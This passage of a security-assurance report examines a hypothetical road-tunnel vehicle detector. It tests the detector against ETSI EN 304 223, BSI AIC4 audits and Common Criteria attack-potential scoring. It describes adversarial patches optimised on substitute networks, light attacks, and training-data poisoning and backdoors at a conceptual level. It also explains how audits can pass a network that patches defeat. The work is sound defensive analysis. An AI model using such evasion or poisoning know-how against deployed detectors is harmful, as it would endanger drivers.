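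For the tunnel, the evidence would be monitoring records and a written statement of the risk the operator accepts. These support the claim that "the operator watches for changes in the system and has knowingly accepted the remaining risk". However, the operator may accept more risk than the drivers would. Under a neighbouring provision, operators choose controls partly by cost and in line with their "corporate risk tolerance", but it is the drivers who could hit the lorry. The word "acceptably" in the top claim therefore needs support from outside the company, such as road-safety regulation.

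Provision 5.2.4-2 covers training data from public sources. ETSI writes that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so it requires them to document where the public data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. A sub-provision recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time. Such records would be useful in a case like the ATLAS exercise on expired domains. If someone reports that a domain changed hands in March, a developer with dated records can tell whether the tunnel's images came from it before or after the change.

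ETSI's pessimism here is justified for attacks that stay hidden in tests. It seems to contradict the remark about easy detection in ETSI's mitigation report, but that remark was about attacks that spoil a model's general performance, which a tester would also find after training.

The records support the claim that "if a source turns out to be contaminated, the developer can tell whether its images are in the training set", but not the sub-claim that contaminated images have left the network unchanged. The provision also does not apply if the supplier took the photographs itself, because the data are then not public. The developer then has to rely on more general provisions, such as 5.2.1-4.1, which requires developers, operators and data custodians to check and sanitise data, and 5.1.2-7, which requires due diligence on external providers. It would be simpler for the contract to require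 dated records of every image.

Under provision 5.2.5-1, developers must ensure that every system they release has been tested "as part of a security assessment process". A test report that identifies the version of the network would show compliance. Taken literally, the provision requires a test but no particular result, so a report that the network failed to detect 90 of 100 patched vehicles would also comply. Compliance supports the claim that "the developer tested this network for security before release".

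Following the nearby recommendations would strengthen that claim considerably. ETSI recommends that developers use independent security testers with relevant technical skills, share the findings with the operator, and test again after major updates. A developer who followed all three recommendations could claim that independent specialists had attacked the version now in the tunnel. An assessor should check which recommendations the developer followed, because a statement of conformity with the requirements does not show this.

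### The guide and the missing conformity document

When ETSI announced TS 104 223, it promised a practical guide with case studies from various deployment environments. The guide appeared a month later, in May 2025, and gives examples for each provision in four scenarios: a chatbot, a fraud detection system, a provider of large language models, and a small organisation that develops an open-access language model. None involves a camera or a physical hazard. The fraud detection scenario is the most helpful to the tunnel's developer because it also concerns predictive AI. For that scenario, ETSI recommends that the threat model cover the development environment as well as the running system, so that it includes poisoning and model tampering.

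The guide refers to the Technical Specification, but it remains usable because the provisions changed little in the European Standard. Its examples are not exhaustive, and organisations may meet the provisions in other ways. It also does not explain how to verify conformity, so an assessor cannot use it to determine whether the tunnel's threat model is good enough for provision 5.1.3-1.

That answer should come from another document, TS 104 216, which EN 304 223 describes as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the provisions. Wired-Gov listed it as in development in January 2026, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since, so the checks it will set out for assessors are not yet known. It might call for attack tests under provision 5.1.2-2 or accept design documents alone, and the value of a conformity claim depends heavily on which. Until it is published, two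 assessors could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same tunnel, so the assurance case should state how the developer interpreted each provision.

In the meantime, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuing conformity assessment of systems that change through updates and retraining. It covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, so it is broader than a set of checks for these 72 provisions. In June 2026, ETSI released TS 104 033, on the security of the computing platforms that train and run models (SecurityWorldMarket, *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms*, 2026). This could help the tunnel's developer support the assumption that nobody can reach the computers running the network. ETSI has also announced a report that applies the principles of EN 304 223 to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary,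 but there is no sign of an equivalent for machine vision.

### The case for a process baseline and its limit

Of the standard's 72 provisions, 51 concern process. The first advantage of process provisions is that they are easy to check. An assessor with no expertise in neural networks can establish in a day whether the developer has an inventory of its data, a plan for incidents and a record of changes to the model. By contrast, checking whether a network resists patches takes a skilled team and a closed tunnel.

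The provisions also apply to almost every system. The road operator may run a public chatbot and a toll fraud detector as well as the tunnel cameras, and one set of provisions covers all three. A required detection rate for patched vehicles would be useless for the chatbot. The provisions also stay relevant for longer. An instruction to review the threat model regularly will still make sense in ten years, whereas a list of attacks to test against would soon be out of date, as the references in the mitigation report show.

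Real incidents also support this approach. Few incidents in ATLAS involve a cleverly computed input, and access control, separate environments and due diligence on suppliers are plausible defences against many of the others. In the case of the image supplier, a developer who knows the origin of every image is in a much better position than one who has only inspected the network and found nothing wrong.

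The limit is that two developers can follow the same process and produce networks that differ widely in robustness. Both might train their staff, document their data, model threats including evasion, hire independent testers and tell the operator what they found, yet one network misses 10 of 100 patched vehicles and the other misses 60. Their evidence for the process and disclosure provisions could be almost identical, although the tunnel with the second network is far more dangerous.

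Provision 5.1.2-2 arguably covers this situation, since most people would agree that a network missing 60 vehicles in 100 does not withstand the attack. They might disagree about a network missing 10, and the standard gives an assessor no way to settle the question. Good processes plausibly tend to produce better networks, but ETSI offers no data on this in EN 304 223, so a developer who relies on it should record it as an assumption.

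In the tunnel's case, the process evidence is more useful for supporting other evidence than for directly supporting the sub-claim about patches. An assessor who reads that the network detected 95 of 100 patched vehicles will ask whether the testers were independent and whether they tested the version now running in the tunnel. The assessor can use records kept under EN 304 223 to answer both questions.

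## The German AIC4 criteria and what an audit attests

A developer can declare that it follows ETSI's EN 304 223 without an outside check. The *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, issued in February 2021 by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), gives independent auditors criteria for checking AI services. It sets a baseline level of security for services that use standard machine learning methods and improve through training data. Providers use it voluntarily.

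### Cloud services, and the catalogue underneath

AIC4 covers cloud services, where the customer uses software that runs on the provider's computers. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, a set of questions and answers about AIC4, explains that the provider and the customer must each analyse their own risks, but that customers usually lack the information to judge the provider's safeguards. The audit report is supposed to give them that information.

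AIC4 was not written for the tunnel's network if it runs on a computer in the operator's control room, although the developer could still use the criteria as a checklist. Suppose instead that the developer runs the detector in a data centre and sells detection to the road operator as a service. The developer is then the provider and the road operator is the customer.

The detector itself fits the catalogue well. BSI intended the catalogue for deep neural networks and two older families of methods, and gives image classification as a typical use. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, would need adapted criteria.

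AIC4 contains only AI-specific criteria, and the rest come from C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud computing, which dates from 2016. For example, C5 criterion OIS-06 requires systematic risk management, and AIC4 criterion SR-02 requires the provider to include AI-specific attacks in it. The road operator therefore usually needs two audit reports. KPMG, which sells these audits, writes that an AIC4 audit is possible only if the provider has a valid C5 attestation, but BSI accepts that a provider could in principle combine AIC4 with a comparable cloud catalogue.

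The criteria fall into seven areas. The middle column of this table draws on a summary in *Explainable AI* by Cognigy, which makes chatbot software and had its platform audited. The right-hand column applies that summary to the tunnel.

| Area | What the provider has to do | Possible evidence for the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Security and robustness | Test for attacks and take measures against manipulation | Threat analysis, reports of patch trials |
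| Performance and functionality | Define and measure how well the service works | Miss rate for ordinary stopped vehicles |
| Reliability | Keep the service running and investigate failures | Logs of outages and missed vehicles |
| Data quality | Use enough training data of suitable quality | Checks on image labels |
| Data management | Use trusted sources, document the data and restrict access | Supplier records, access lists |
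| Explainability | Make decisions understandable where necessary | Analysis of what triggers an alarm |
| Bias | Find and reduce systematic errors | Miss rates for each kind of vehicle |

BSI considers bias only where it affects information security. Miss rates for each kind of vehicle could still matter, because an unusually high rate for white vans may be a sign of poisoning.

### What the security and robustness criteria ask for

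The provider starts with a threat assessment. SR-02 requires the tunnel's developer to include AI-specific attacks in its risk management, and BSI says this covers attacks that extract data from a model. A table of the NIST attack classes would be good evidence, though the developer could choose another method.

According to Cognigy, the provider must develop suitable tests for detecting malicious attacks and run them regularly. The provider decides which tests are suitable, though the auditor can object.

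For countermeasures, BSI expects providers to systematically analyse the consequences of poor robustness and to implement safeguards that improve robustness. In the tunnel, the analysis would trace how a missed vehicle could lead to a collision, and the safeguards might be adversarial training and a radar. Because improvement is relative, a network that missed 60 of 100 patched vehicles last year has improved if it misses 50 this year.

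The criteria rely on disclosure to deal with the risk that remains. The provider must explain in the audit report what form of robustness the service has, how far it ensures that robustness and what the limitations are. The customer then decides whether this is sufficient and bears the remaining risk. Drivers don't receive the report, but the road operator does, and if the provider discloses that nobody has tested the detector with patches larger than half a square metre, the operator can ask for more trials or add its own radar.

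In its explanation of these duties, BSI does not prescribe an attack that every provider must run, an attack strength or a detection rate. It also warns that having a report does not imply that the robustness is appropriate for the customer's application. BSI calls the extent to which anyone can audit robustness in general "an open question at present".

### What the auditor gives an opinion on

Auditors carry out this work under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts. Rödl & Partner (2025), an audit and consulting firm, names it as the basis for C5 attestations, and Cognigy says the same of AIC4.

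The provider first writes a system description, which covers the service and its controls. A control is a routine such as "before each release, two engineers test the network with printed patches, and the head of security signs the results". The auditor compares the description and the controls with the criteria, gathers evidence and gives an opinion.

centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) shows how narrow the subject of an opinion is. centron is a German cloud provider, and its attestation covers the description of the internal control system for one named service. The audit firm ADVANTA issued it without restrictions in a report dated 12 June 2026. This is a C5 attestation, but an AIC4 audit has the same basic form. In the tunnel's case, the auditor would give an opinion on the developer's controls. The network is what those controls act on, and the auditor need not attack it.

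*BSI C5*, a service description by BDO, another audit firm, distinguishes two types of C5 report. Type 1 assesses the design of the controls, and Type 2 assesses their effectiveness over a period. Cognigy describes the same two steps for AIC4, with the second audit a few months after the first.

The difference matters to the road operator because the developer could introduce patch trials in February, receive a Type 1 report as of 1 March and stop the trials in April. The report would remain accurate, because the control was well designed and in place on 1 March. A Type 2 report for the whole year should reveal the gap. Germany's digital healthcare system accepts only Type 2 C5 attestations, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*.

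ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance, and readers of a report should check which one the auditor gives. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion, for example that the controls operated effectively. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise.

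One reason is that auditors often work from samples. Suppose the developer released 40 updates of the network in a year and skipped the patch trials for two of them. An auditor who picks 10 updates at random and asks for the test reports has a chance of (30/40) × (29/39), or about 56 per cent, of missing both. If the auditor picks 25, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. A good auditor would also look for other kinds of evidence, such as whether the release software blocks an update that has no signed test report.

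Either way, the assurance applies to the statement about the controls. "Reasonable assurance" is not a level of confidence that the detector will notice a patched vehicle.

If the auditor finds a skipped trial, the report should record it. Cognigy calls such an entry an "exception" and says that providers usually go through a readiness assessment with the auditing partner first, so that problems surface before the audit. This is a sensible way to get problems fixed, but it means that a report without exceptions may describe a company that fixed its problems only recently. Who carried out the readiness assessment also matters, since BSI says that a report's usefulness depends partly on the auditor's independence.

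BSI does not select the auditors, take part in the audits or review the reports. No procedure exists for certifying that a provider meets AIC4, although KPMG refers to "AIC4 certification". If a supplier tells the road operator that it is "AIC4-certified", the operator should ask for the audit report and find out what the supplier means by the term.

### A clean report on a network that a patch defeats

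Suppose the developer's system description contains three controls. Each year, staff review the threat analysis, which includes printed patches. Before each release, testers put 20 patches from published research on a vehicle, each in five positions, and the network must detect the vehicle in at least 80 of the 100 trials. The head of security then signs the results.

Over the year, every release scores above 90. The auditor inspects the threat analysis, the test reports and the signatures, finds no exceptions and issues a Type 2 report with an unrestricted opinion. A month later, an attacker trains a substitute network on public traffic images, optimises a patch against it and prints the patch. The tunnel's network misses the vehicle in 70 of 100 images.

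The auditor's opinion was accurate. The developer ran the trials it described, and the network passed them. But the developer had chosen the patches and the figure of 80, and its testers never designed a patch specifically against this network. A clean report would have been even easier to obtain if the control had only required the head of security to review the results and document a decision.

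Auditors also judge whether a control is suitable for meeting the criterion, so one who knows the research on evasion could refuse to accept 20 old patches as a suitable test. This safeguard is probably the most valuable part of the audit for the patch claim, but it depends on the individual auditor. A colleague with a background in conventional IT might accept the same control, and the developer could defend it because the criteria don't require a particular attack or result. The road operator can't tell from the word "unrestricted" which kind of auditor did the audit, so it needs to read the description of the tests.

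An audit could instead assess a claim about the network. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness audit as an assessment of whether the evidence supports a specific claim, with stated conditions and an acceptance criterion. On this account, a test produces observations, and the auditor has to judge whether they are adequate. For the tunnel, the auditor would begin with the claim that "the detector misses at most 5 in 100 vehicles carrying a patch designed by someone who knows the network". The 20 published patches would not be enough evidence for that claim.

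The method for such audits is still at an early stage. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 publications and derived 43 requirements for a robustness-auditing framework. They asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements, and about 81 per cent of the ratings expressed agreement. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains, which applies to the part of the tunnel's case that involves the image supplier. The survey shows that the requirements seem sensible to people in the field, but nobody has yet evaluated how well they work in real audits.

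In the assurance case, a Type 2 report without exceptions can support the claim that "between January and December, the developer operated the controls in its system description, and an independent auditor found them suitable for the AIC4 criteria". This is stronger than the developer's own statement that it follows ETSI's provisions, because an auditor with a professional reputation to lose has checked the developer's statement against the records. Like the records kept under EN 304 223, the report supports the patch trials but cannot replace them. It gives an assessor less reason to fear that the developer invented or selectively kept the results.

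The report is similarly useful for the contaminated images. Criterion DM-02 concerns access management, so the auditor can check who could alter training data inside the developer's organisation. But access control, like hashes, does nothing about images that arrived contaminated. The system description should make clear whether the audit's scope included the supplier.

Owotogbe and colleagues also point out that changes in the model, its data or its surroundings can make earlier results less representative. A report on last year's controls does not cover a network that the developer retrained in January. BSI recommends that customers request new reports regularly, for example every year. A context element in the tunnel's case should therefore give the audit period and the versions of the network released during it.

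### AIC4 since 2021

Cognigy announced in 2021 that the audit firm PwC had successfully audited its platform. It also wrote that PwC had audited a Deutsche Telekom service based on that platform, though the same page lists Deutsche Telekom among the companies that were interested or still in the process. Neither company appears to have published an AIC4 report. The announcement leaves out what the tunnel's operator would want to know, including which attacks were tested and any exceptions.

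The 2021 edition is still current. BSI has decided not to update it while international work on test criteria and methods is moving quickly, although it promises in another answer on the same page to cover reinforcement learning in a future revision. The catalogue is still in use. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, invited comments until March 2025 on a comparison between its own AI controls and AIC4 (*AICM mapping to BSI AI C4 Catalog*), and KPMG continues to offer audits.

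BSI published C5:2026 on 7 April 2026 to replace the 2020 edition of the cloud catalogue that AIC4 builds on, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*. heise online reports a revised structure with sub-criteria, more precise rules for software containers and new material on quantum-resistant encryption. KPMG says that the new edition becomes binding for assessment periods from 1 June 2027 and that providers may use it earlier. An AIC4 audit in 2027 could therefore combine AI criteria from 2021 with cloud criteria from 2026. The auditor would have to check that each C5 criterion AIC4 relies on, such as the one on risk management, still has a counterpart in the new structure.

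*New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), by the security company usd, reports that BSI's more recent work on AI criteria includes two catalogues published in 2025, one for the financial sector and one for federal government organisations. BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) suggests methods and tools for technical tests and document checks. The consultancy d-fine, in *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, counts almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security and robustness, and says that each comes with evaluation requirements and suitable test methods.

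The catalogue supports more direct testing of the model than an audit of controls does. For a bank's fraud detector, a tester can look up a robustness criterion and a method for testing it, whereas an AIC4 auditor might only check that the bank's supplier had run some test. d-fine thinks other sectors could use the catalogue as a guide. The tunnel's developer could copy its format, with a criterion for printed patches, a trial method and a tool for generating the patterns, but would still have to decide how strong the patches should be and how many misses to allow.

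## Rating how much effort an attack takes

The tunnel's developer can use attack potential as a scale for how strong the patches should be. The scale comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smartcards. The evaluation method is also a standard, ISO/IEC 18045. ISO (2026) has issued a new edition, and the 2022 text is free to download as Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). An assurance case that uses the scale's points should name the edition, because a revision could change them.

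### Five factors and a sum

The evaluator works out what an attacker would have to do, scores the attack on five factors and adds the points. These are the values in the 2022 text:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A day or less 0; up to a week 1; up to a fortnight 2; up to a month 4; up to two, three, four, five or six months 7, 10, 13, 15 or 17 respectively; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
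| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

A proficient attacker knows how products of this type behave, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. Knowledge of the product is restricted if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical if only a few individuals have it. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, and moderate if the attacker needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred. Equipment is specialised if it takes some effort to obtain, which includes writing more extensive attack programs.

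The evaluator then looks up the sum:

| Sum | Attack potential needed | Highest evaluation level still met | Feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 | Very low |

The last column shows the scale from the carmakers' standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which is the reverse of the others. On this scale, "high" means that an attack is easy to carry out, so a supplier's report that rates a patch attack "high" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which scale the supplier used.

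The points are conventions. Common Criteria describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjustments for particular technologies. They also leave out motivation, because it is hard to turn an attacker's motives into a probability of attack. A determined group may spend months on an attack that needs 24 points while one that needs 7 never happens, so the score can't supply the likelihood estimates that the NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS lack.

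### From "secure" to "resists attackers up to this level"

AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 are levels of vulnerability analysis. At AVA_VAN.4, the product has to resist attackers with Moderate potential. The evaluator searches for weaknesses, tests them and scores how much effort each successful attack takes. The product fails if any successful attack scores fewer than 20 points. The evaluator reports attacks that score 20 or more as residual vulnerabilities, and the product can still pass with these. In an assurance case, a residual vulnerability is a defeater that the developer has answered by limiting the claim.

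For the tunnel, "acceptably secure" could become "the evaluator found no patch attack that succeeds with fewer than 20 points". An assessor can challenge each factor behind the score separately, for example by asking why the attack needs an expert. The claim has to keep the words "the evaluator found" because the result depends on where the evaluator looked. At the two lowest levels, Common Criteria does not expect evaluators to know specific conference papers or university theses, where much evasion research appears. A detector could therefore pass at AVA_VAN.2 without being tested against a patch. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, evaluators have to include that literature in their search.

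The sums also look more exact than they are. A worked example in Common Criteria involves a terminal that users unlock with a code of at least four digits, without repeated digits or runs such as 7654. Excluding the 14 runs from the 5,040 four-digit codes without repeated digits leaves 5,026. An attacker who can try 60 an hour needs about 42 hours on average. The example gives this attack 1 point and rates it below Basic. But under the tables, 42 hours adds one point and easy access adds another, so the total should be 2, and Basic starts at 0. The one-point discrepancy does no harm here, but it could change the result for an attack that scores 19 or 20.

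### One patch at four stages

The first attacker to defeat the tunnel's network might spend three to four weeks on it (4 points). The work needs an expert (6) who has seen a design document that the developer shares with road operators under a non-disclosure agreement (3). The attacker drives through repeatedly to film the lighting and makes a few test stops (4). The attacker also writes a substantial program to optimise the pattern (4). The total is 21, which is High. Common Criteria gives the same total as an example of failure at AVA_VAN.5. At AVA_VAN.4, the detector would pass, with the patch recorded as a residual vulnerability.

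The score falls as information about the attack spreads:

| Stage | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First discovery | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 21 (High) |
| Method published in a paper | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 (Moderate) |
| Attack code published | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 (Basic) |
| Pattern published, ready to print | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (Basic) |

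The second row still requires an expert because ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) counts implementing a new attack from a paper as expert work. The third row's total is probably too high, which favors the developer. Someone with working code may need to stop in the tunnel only once, which would make access easy and reduce the total to 4 without changing the band.

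The attack's rating falls by 14 points between the first and third rows, although the tunnel doesn't change. If the developer claimed resistance to Moderate attackers because the only known patch needed 21 points, the claim would become false as soon as somebody posted the code. The claim therefore needs a date, and should be reviewed when code for a similar detector is published.

The starting figure of 21 also depends on the product being hard to obtain. If the developer sells the same camera unit to many operators, the attacker can buy one and experiment on it at home, so access scores 0. If the unit also reveals everything in the design document, knowledge scores 0 too. The first discovery would then need only 14 points, and the detector would fail at AVA_VAN.4.

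### Separating discovery from repetition

Smartcard evaluators have for years accounted for attackers who repeat an attack someone else found. Under their rules, the laboratory scores the effort of finding and demonstrating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card, then adds the two scores. The laboratory has to assume that a different attacker repeats the attack with full instructions from the first. ENISA acknowledges that this is a worst case, since rival criminals may not share what they know. ENISA uses the same split for security boxes, a separate product category. The 2025 smartcard text was still awaiting adoption by the European Commission when ENISA posted it.

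The smartcard points differ from the general ones. Applied to the patch, they might come out like this:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Copies of the product | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Standard: 2 |
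| Total | 13 | 7 |

The two columns add up to 20, but this total should not be looked up in the general bands, because they are based on different points. For the tunnel, the separate columns are more useful than their sum. The effort is rated 13 for a skilled group that attacks this tunnel first and 7 for everyone who comes later.

An attack can also lose its discovery points. According to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which the EU text is based, certification bodies decide together when a new type of attack counts as "mature". From then on, developing it earns no points for time or expertise. If the certification bodies declared patch attacks mature, the 13 points could fall to as few as 5. Machine learning has no body that makes such decisions, so each laboratory would have to judge whether patch attacks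 are mature.

The smartcard rules also give no points for repeating an attack if the first attacker extracts a master key common to all the cards, because the instructions already contain the key. In the tunnel, a pattern that fools every copy of a detector is similar, except that whoever follows the instructions still has to print it and stop a vehicle.

### How carmakers use the score

ISO/SAE 21434 requires carmakers to rate how feasible each attack is but leaves the method open. An annex gives three examples, one of which uses the five factors. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, describe the other two. One rates an attack only by how remote the attacker can be. The other multiplies four numbers from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws:

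*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

The letters stand for the attack vector, the complexity, the privileges the attacker needs and user involvement. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) shows that both methods rate every attack with a physical vector as "very low", whatever the product. In the CVSS version, *V* is 0.20 for a physical attack, so *E* can't exceed 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 is very low. An analyst who classified the printed patch as physical would therefore give it the lowest rating before looking at the network.

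The five-factor method doesn't have this problem, but its example values for time jump from 4 points for an attack of up to one month to 17 for one of up to six months. If the first discovery of the patch took five weeks instead of four, its total would rise from 21 to 34, and its rating would change from low feasibility to very low. Under Common Criteria, the same extra week would raise the total to only 24. EVITA, an earlier research project on vehicle security that Abouelnaga and Jakobs also describe, gives 10 points for up to six months, so the total would be 27.

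Breier and Hou examined how far such scores depend on what attackers already know. They took four attacks on car electronics, assigned points based on published cases, and compared the first attacker with a follower. An attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to disrupt a software check scores 27 points for the first attacker and 11 for a follower with a spare unit on a workbench. The 16-point difference comes entirely from time. The follower's score is 21 if they have to remove the unit from someone else's car and put it back unnoticed, and 15 if they are a repair workshop. The same weakness in the same component can therefore receive any of the four ratings. Breier and Hou chose the points themselves, so the 16-point difference measures how sensitive the scale is, and real attackers might differ.

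Breier and Hou's remedy is to give a product no credit for resistance that nobody has demonstrated. Until the required evidence exists, the analyst uses the follower's score. If the harm is severe and the result extends to other units, they accept only test results that the analysts can review, not a supplier's summary. They wrote these rules for hardware attacks on cars, but the rules would suit the tunnel well. The developer would start from 7 points for the patch and could claim more only after trials in which people with the published code failed.

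### Where the factors fit machine learning badly

Evaluators are most likely to make errors when scoring white-box access, because they could mistake a cautious assumption about what the attacker knows for something the attacker must work to obtain. An evaluator might count the network's weights as critical information, worth 11 points, which would raise the score for the first discovery from 21 to 29. The detector would then pass at the highest level because the testers had been given more help.

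The evaluator should instead ask what an attacker would need to know to succeed. Attacks transfer well from substitute networks, so the attacker may not need any secret information. Knowledge would then score 0 points, and the first discovery would fall to 18, which is Moderate, before adding any points for the extra time spent training the substitute. The laboratory can check this by giving one team the weights and another only public information, then comparing their patches. The smartcard rules similarly require laboratories to record whether they used samples with known secrets.

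Expertise is also hard to score when attack code is public. This problem is not new, as Common Criteria mentions freely distributed tools that let people with little skill carry out sophisticated attacks. But machine learning researchers routinely release their code with the paper, so the second and third stages of the patch may occur on the same day.

AI agents that write and debug software could have the same effect even when nobody releases code. If an agent can turn a paper into a working attack, the expert's 6 points and the week of programming may both disappear. ENISA counts online services as equipment and treats equipment that costs up to €10,000 as standard, so a subscription to an agent would add almost nothing to the score. The rules don't settle whether the person using it is then a layman or still has to be proficient. A laboratory could test this by giving the paper and an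 agent to people without a background in machine learning and timing them. The results would fall under an existing Common Criteria rule, which requires evaluators who combine certified products to re-examine an old weakness if new technology has significantly reduced the effort of exploiting it.

Attacks on networks also tend to work only some of the time, whereas the scoring starts from an attack that has succeeded. If a patch hides the vehicle in one stop out of 20, the attacker needs 20 stops on average. Common Criteria lets the evaluator choose a value between 1 and 4 for access when an attack takes 20 samples. In the tunnel, an operator would surely notice long before the twentieth stop. The evaluator might then rule the attack out, just as the method allows when an attacker needs two weeks on site and patrols would catch them. But needing 20 stops on average would not deter an attacker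 who has to succeed only once.

Poisoning fits the rating scheme worst because it happens before the product exists. The "window of opportunity" would have to describe access to the supplier's image collection a year before release. The score also depends almost entirely on who the attacker is. A dishonest employee of the supplier might need a week (1), proficiency (3), restricted knowledge of the labelling scheme (3), no special access (0) and an ordinary computer (0), for a total of 7. The total could be three times as high for an outsider who first had to break into the supplier's servers.

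A more basic obstacle is that evaluators score attacks they have shown to work on the product. They can't show this for a backdoor, because a clean network has none and they don't know the trigger in a contaminated one. Breier and Hou leave supply-chain tampering out of their method because the attacker's opportunities and the sources of evidence differ. Common Criteria deals with product swaps during delivery through secure delivery procedures. For the tunnel, a laboratory could contaminate a copy of the training images, let the developer's staff run their normal checks and retrain the network, and see whether anyone notices. The effort needed to get past those checks would be a meaningful score for the developer's process, but it would not show that the network now in the tunnel is clean.

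### Published attempts to rate attacks on networks

The attempt closest to the tunnel case concerns cameras in self-driving vehicles. In *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 security papers and rated the published attacks with a modified version of ISO/SAE 21434. They dropped elapsed time, arguing that it loses its meaning for attacks that exploit hardware characteristics. For the attacker's knowledge, they gave 0 points to black-box attacks, 5 to grey-box and 11 to white-box. For the window of opportunity, they used the distance at which the original researchers tested the attack, with 0 points for up to 100 metres and 10 for less than 10 centimetres.

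Most of the attacks with computed stickers and objects were rated low risk, largely because they needed white-box knowledge or special equipment. All the high-risk physical attacks used light, and two of them needed only standard equipment and little expertise. In the tunnel, the strong lamp may therefore be a more practical means of attack than the patch.

These results depend heavily on how knowledge is scored. A patch that an expert designs with the weights and specialised equipment, for a camera 40 metres away, scores 6 + 11 + 0 + 4 = 21 and has low feasibility. If the expert gets the same pattern from a substitute network, it scores 10 and has high feasibility. Kühr and colleagues rated each attack as its inventors had presented it, so an attack whose inventors used the weights for convenience may be more feasible than its rating. The scores also leave out elapsed time, so they don't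 reflect the weeks of work that published code saves a later attacker.

*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) estimates an attack's probability of success instead of adding points. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. Yamaguchi measured how often each method of generating misleading images fooled the classifier, then multiplied that rate by a factor for ease of use, which was 0.9 if the method came in a public software library and 0.7 otherwise. The best method's result in each scenario is then multiplied by the probabilities of the conventional steps, such as putting a sticker on a sign. A weighted sum over the scenarios gives the figure for the whole system.

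Yamaguchi tried this on classifiers for road signs, chest X-rays and items of clothing, with 13 attack methods and 50 test images. The route through a substitute network needed the fewest queries, which supports the view that query counts give weak protection. For the clothing classifier, four defences had very different effects:

| Defence | Estimated attack probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00105 |
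| Adversarial training | 0.00158 |
| Weaker substitute networks | 0.00104 |
| Harder access for queries | 0.000538 |
| Limit on queries | 0.0000279 |
| Adversarial training and limit on queries | 0.0000131 |

Adversarial training stopped most attacks through substitute networks, but it made the overall figure worse because one query-based attack became more successful. This method of rating can therefore reveal interactions that a separate score for each attack would miss. The result would not apply to the tunnel, where the attacker can't send queries. The weight on query attacks there should be close to zero, so adversarial training would probably get a much better rating.

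The probabilities also depend on values that Yamaguchi assigned, which are between 0.01 and 0.1 for each conventional step. In a scenario with two such steps, the choice of values can change the result by a factor of 100, more than the best single defence does. The figures are more useful for comparing defences within one tree than for estimating how often attacks succeed.

Schröder and Breier were more sceptical in their framework for measuring the risk to machine learning models in automated driving. Breier and Hou report that they used separate indicators for the damage and the attacker's effort, and concluded that a single value cannot express the effort. For the tunnel, that is a good reason to show the five scores as well as their sum.

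ISO/IEC 19989, a series of standards on evaluating the security of biometric systems, adapts the attack potential scale to products that rely on a sensor, such as face and fingerprint readers. Holding a mask up to a face reader is much like parking a patched vehicle in front of a camera, so a method for the tunnel could build on these standards.

### What different laboratories would have to agree on

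A score is weak evidence if a second laboratory would give a different one. Breier and Hou cite criticism from within the car industry that the five-factor method produces inconsistent results, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity in very different ways. Errors in published formulas can also make scores differ. Kühr and colleagues calculate risk on a scale from 1 to 5, but their printed formula rounds too early and can only produce 1 or 5. Their risk matrix shows the intended values, but a laboratory that programmed the formula would get different ones.

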